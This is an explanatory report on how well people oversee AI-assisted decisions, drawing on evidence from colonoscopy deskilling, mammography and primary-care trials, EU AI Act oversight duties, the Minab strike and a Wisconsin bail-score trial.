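When catch rates fall, reviewers' working conditions may be the cause. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many processed notices without proper review. Training them to recognise automation bias would have done little to improve their checking while the targets remained.

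Overseers may also lose the skill they need. The first direct evidence from medicine came in 2025 from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

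A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the AI caused the fall in detection, because the patients or the season may have differed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

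A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
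|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced group seems to have kept part of its gain, mostly because some doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. That change alone would have raised the group's detection rate to 35.8%, even if every doctor's own rate had stayed the same as at the start.

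The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Polish doctors were also still using AI with other patients when they were measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. A hospital that uses AI every day and occasionally has to work without it is closer to the Polish situation.

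The sealed first judgment lets a hospital continually measure how well its physicians perform without seeing the AI's answer. But Pedersen and colleagues calculated that detecting a five-point change would take 688 examinations per phase in each group, so only a department's combined record is likely to show a decline.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the problem will be worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. The person cannot review everything as fast as the agent works, so she starts approving out of habit. She also does less of the underlying work, so she gets worse at judging it. The developer may then train the next version on her approvals, which rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim.

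A search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while following a long plan. The paper gives this difference in response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Explanations still depend on the reader's skill and attention, even though some people expect better ones to solve the problem. According to the paper, much of the alignment that some hope will make oversight unnecessary relies on human ratings, which become less reliable if the raters are tired or out of practice.

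This position paper relies on uneven evidence. It describes the training loop as a possibility, and some of its support comes from users' own accounts of their difficulties. The colonoscopy results suggest that loss of skill is not certain, but that ignoring the risk would be unsafe. The paper's remedies include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and an end to targets that discourage scrutiny. It also recommends that nobody approve an output they benefit from.

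A hospital could test the argument by randomly assigning some reviewers to regular sessions without AI, then tracking every reviewer's unaided accuracy and how many seeded errors each one catches over a year. If neither measure fell in either group, the argument would be wrong for that department over that period. If they fell only among reviewers without the sessions, the practice would be worth keeping.

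### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

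These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty about automation bias only on the provider, because the deployer controls workload, training and the time available for each case. They think courts could read Article 26 as extending the duty to deployers. They also fear that providers will treat adding a notice as enough. A hospital could then comply by showing its physicians a warning about automation bias, even if it gave them only 30 seconds per patient.

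Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because a careful person could have made the same mistake, and for some decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine records, including time stamps that might reveal hurried approvals. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive. Seeded errors would be a relatively cheap version of such a test.

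Meeting the Act's oversight requirements may not be enough to comply with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated even if a trained person signed it.

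In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable and shifting blame to the person who signs off on its decisions. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

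The history of IBM's Watson for Oncology supports Green's concern. The EDPS paper describes how the system sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments while its makers relied on doctors to catch the errors, although many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to do so. Green's argument does not show that oversight always fails, and some reviewers in earlier experiments did correct an AI's mistakes. But he is right that organisations should have to show that their oversight works. An organisation that has never measured how often its overseers catch errors should not cite them as a reason to trust a system.

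### The strike on a school in Minab

Records matter most after a disaster, when people disagree about what went wrong. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

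Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public cannot yet tell which account is right.

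Each explanation would leave different traces. If the intelligence was outdated, the record should show the date of the images and when someone last checked what the building was. If people ignored warnings, it should show who received them, when, and what they did next. Over-reliance on AI is harder to establish, because investigators would need the system's exact output, the evidence on the approver's screen, the time she had and any changes she made. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel or prepared targets in advance, so the average alone does not show how long anyone spent on this target.

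The AI Act would not have required such records, because it excludes military systems. Hospitals also need them. After a missed clot, investigators should be able to find out which version of the AI was running, whether its copy of the patient's record included the knee operation, what warnings the software displayed, and what the physician decided before and after she saw the AI's answer. The log should also show how many patients she had at the time. If it contains only her name and her approval, the hospital will struggle to find out why the system failed and can easily blame her instead.

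## What trials in real settings have found

A hospital can't measure how well its own overseers perform until it has installed an AI system, so before then it has to rely on what others have found. Most experiments on checking an AI have been vignette studies, in which professionals judge written cases instead of live ones.

A vignette can make an AI look better or worse than it would be in practice. Its writer has already gathered the findings and left out most of the irrelevant detail, so the knee operation would be one line on a single page. In practice, a physician has to ask about it or find it in a long record while other patients wait.

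Errors are also far more common in experiments than in practice. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of diagnoses in American outpatient care are wrong, whereas one group in the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians got wrong advice in half of its cases. Wrong advice seemed to lower accuracy by about 28 percentage points in the cases it affected, or 14 points across all cases. If only one recommendation in twenty were wrong, the same effect would lower average accuracy by 1.4 points. The loss per error could be larger on a ward, though, because people check less closely when errors are rare.

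People in an experiment read the AI's advice because they have come to take part, but a busy clinician may ignore it. Researchers also know the correct answer to a written case in advance, whereas a cancer that screening missed can take two years to appear.

### Using a risk score to decide how many radiologists look

The largest randomised trial took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every woman's mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale its makers had set so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025,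 *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% for further tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

This was only partly an AI-second arrangement, because the radiologists could see the overall score before looking at the images. A score of 2 might have made a radiologist less careful, and a score of 10 more careful.

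In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) completed the trial by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
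| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers with no significant rise in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the result just met that standard.

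The gain in the last row needs careful interpretation, because every extra cancer found at screening raises the percentage, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI support, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82, compared with 93 without AI). Some of the 76 would probably have surfaced at a later screening, and finding those earlier may have helped. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not become more common. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment, as Sánchez points out.

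The trial also had just 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, who used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. In the earlier mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions much more often, so a clinic with junior staff might not get the same results from a single reading.

### An alert after the radiologist's own reading

The Swedish trial cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. A German study shows more clearly what an independent check contributes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists still read every examination. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used software with a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without the AI's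 help on suspicious findings. If she judged them normal but the AI classified them as highly suspicious, the software showed her the area and prompted her to reconsider.

The software displayed this alert in 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in a hundred. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers found in that group. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a good yield for such a rare interruption.

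Radiologists also caught cancers that the AI had missed. They sent 8,032 examinations that it had tagged as normal for further discussion, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. About 1% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 38% of those prompted by alerts.

The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway, so they can't all be counted as extra detections. The count also leaves out any cancers behind the 1,156 alerts that radiologists did not accept. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, with no rise in recalls. That comparison is weaker than the Swedish one because radiologists chose when to use the software, and they used it more on examinations that the AI classified as normal. More than half of the gain was in non-invasive cancers, and the rise in invasive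 ones could be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

AI that assists during the first judgment, rather than checking it afterwards, has also raised detection. Sánchez reviews two randomised trials of AI that points out possible growths to the doctor during a colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it, and the gain came mostly from small growths. In the other, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer.

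### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

In screening, the AI answers a narrow question about an image. Primary care is closer to the chest-pain case, because a clinician has to decide what to ask, which tests to order, what the patient has and how to treat it. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool reviews what the officers write in the patient's record.

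Clinicians had to press a button to run Penda's first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before she continues, either keeping her decision or changing it.

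Penda at first considered running the check when clinicians sent patients to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians also learned to ignore red warnings when they saw too many, so Penda relaxed the rules for incomplete medical histories.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly given to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians read the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. In the main period of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in the AI group, compared with 35%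 in the other group, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

These reductions appeared only after Penda worked to get clinicians to respond to the AI's warnings. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the AI ran but showed clinicians nothing. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. Because Penda made these changes together, the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

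A hospital that copies this should be careful about making fewer unresolved warnings the target, because clinicians can reduce them by giving in to bad advice as well as by correcting mistakes. Clinicians also should not assume that a green signal means the diagnosis is right. The reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the AI's last signal on the diagnosis was green.

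OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study, and several of its staff helped write it. The reviewers judged only written notes, and two who read notes from the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond.

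### Better notes and patients' health

A trial designed to measure patients' health began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel.

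| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others, so the raw comparison could be skewed if that clinic's patients were more or less sick than those elsewhere. The trial does not show that the AI helped patients. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

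The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI. But the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and considered 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, the most common failure was probably ignoring some or all of it. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study included a campaign to get clinicians to respond to it. If some clinicians in the comparison group had used AI Consult in the earlier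 study, what they learned from it may also have reduced the difference between the groups.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why better notes might not lead to healthier patients. The study involved 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A worker questioned and examined each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

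The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the AI's feedback helpful. University physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results supported the examining physicians' assessment. The feedback led workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for urinary infections and anaemia, and the workers detected no more disease overall.

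Someone who reads only the notes can check whether the plan fits the findings, but not whether the worker missed a finding. The AI has the same limitation. Its feedback improved when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded. But the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was not the whole problem.

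The workers were also poor at sorting good advice from bad. The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and picked the helpful ones only slightly more often than chance, even though they had formed their own judgment first and had been warned in training that the AI could be wrong. The workers never treated these patients, and many cases were beyond their usual duties, so the results may not apply to physicians.

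The Nigerian result means that a hospital should not treat better-looking notes as evidence of better care, though care in Kenya may still have improved. The hospital could ask a second physician to examine a sample of patients, as the Nigerian clinics did.

### A stethoscope that someone has to pick up

AI Consult runs automatically, but many tools help only if a clinician decides to use them. *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (2026) reports a trial in British general practice of a stethoscope that uses AI to check for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and faulty valves. According to Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, researchers randomly assigned 96 practices with 701,933 patients to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to continue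 as usual.

Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the stethoscopes worked well, but the number of heart failure diagnoses did not rise significantly. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure.

Both results can be true. The first compares whole practices, including patients whom nobody examined with the device, and is the only randomized comparison of the two. The second covers people whom doctors chose to examine, who may already have been more likely to have heart failure. Even if the device doubled diagnoses among them, the overall effect could be small. Digital Health reports that the device's trial included 12,725 patients, less than 2% of those registered at the 96 practices. If the practices would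 normally make 200 diagnoses, 20 of them in patients examined with the device, doubling those 20 would raise the total by only 10%. An increase of that size is easy to miss when diagnosis rates vary between practices.

A hospital that buys such a tool should therefore record how many eligible patients it reaches, because improving the tool's accuracy will do little for patients it never reaches.

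### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

In medicine, a biopsy or a follow-up visit eventually reveals many mistakes, but a judge who requires cash bail may never learn whether it was necessary. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare decisions despite this missing information, and analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

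The tool is a fixed formula, not an AI reasoner. It scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, using age and criminal history but not race or sex. It recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

The method counts a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who goes on to offend, or requires bail from someone who would not have offended if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. Here is how the method gets round this, using invented numbers for 1,000 cases in each group:

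| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 550 | 570 |
| Released, new offence | 150 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about the same number of people in each, *N*, would not offend if released. The judge alone required unnecessary bail from *N* − 550 people, and the judge with the score from *N* − 570. *N* is unknown, but it cancels out in the difference, so the score prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions.

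No group of defendants had their cases decided by the formula alone, so the method can give only a range for how the formula compares with the judge. Cases where the two agree don't affect the difference in their errors. Suppose the judge released 220 people for whom the formula recommended bail, and 50 of them offended. The formula was right about those 50 and wrong about the other 170. Suppose also that the judge required bail from 80 people whom the formula would have released. Nobody knows how many of them would have offended if released. If none would have, the judge made 130 errors in these 300 cases (50 + 80) and the formula made 170. If all would have, the judge made 50 and the formula made 250. The formula therefore made between 40 and 200 more errors than the judge, which is enough to show that the judge did better.

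In the real data on 1,891 first arrests, showing the judge the formula's recommendation made her agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change how often she was wrong. The formula alone would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did, and its overall error rate was significantly higher than hers for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

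Which system is better depends on how harmful each type of error is. The judge alone was clearly preferable to the formula if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found a benefit from showing the judge the recommendation, but only for defendants with high scores and a warning for violence. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

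These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge handled cases with and without the recommendation, so she could have learned what the formula tends to recommend and applied that in both. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released, even if that person pays it and offends anyway.

The earlier evidence on credit and intelligence comes from past or invented cases, so it has the same weaknesses as medical vignettes. A bank or intelligence agency would need to run tests on its own live decisions before relying on this evidence.

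### What separated the better results

The clearest gains came from tasks where the AI answered a narrow question and a further test checked its answer. A woman recalled after a mammogram has more scans and perhaps a biopsy before any cancer treatment, and these usually catch a false alarm. In Nigeria, the AI commented on the whole plan, and the worker's judgment was the only check on bad suggestions before they entered the revised version.

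The better arrangements also delivered the AI's output to someone who was about to act on it. The German software interrupted when a radiologist was about to call an examination normal, and Penda's results improved after it sped up its warnings and coached clinicians to respond to them. But good delivery is not enough if the advice is poor. The Wisconsin judge saw the formula's recommendations at the right time, but they were no better than her own decisions.

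These explanations are plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in staff, AI systems and measures of success. Few studies tested one part of the oversight by itself.

| Part of the arrangement | Closest evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Person judges first | Sweden (in part), Germany, Kenya and Nigeria used it, but none compared it with AI-first |
| List of explanations, search for contrary evidence, explicit base rates | None tested these separately |
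| Independent check | The German alert; AI Consult against no alerts |
| Coaching to respond to warnings | A before-and-after comparison in Kenya, mixed with software changes |

Hospitals could fill one of these gaps by giving every physician the same AI and randomly assigning only some of them to use, for example, the merged list of diagnoses. They could run the AI silently, as Penda did, to count what the other physicians would have seen. Several hospitals would have to run the trial together, because missed clots are rare. If physicians miss two per 1,000 patients with chest pain, the trial would need roughly 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to one per 1,000, and more if patients of the same physician tend to have similar results.
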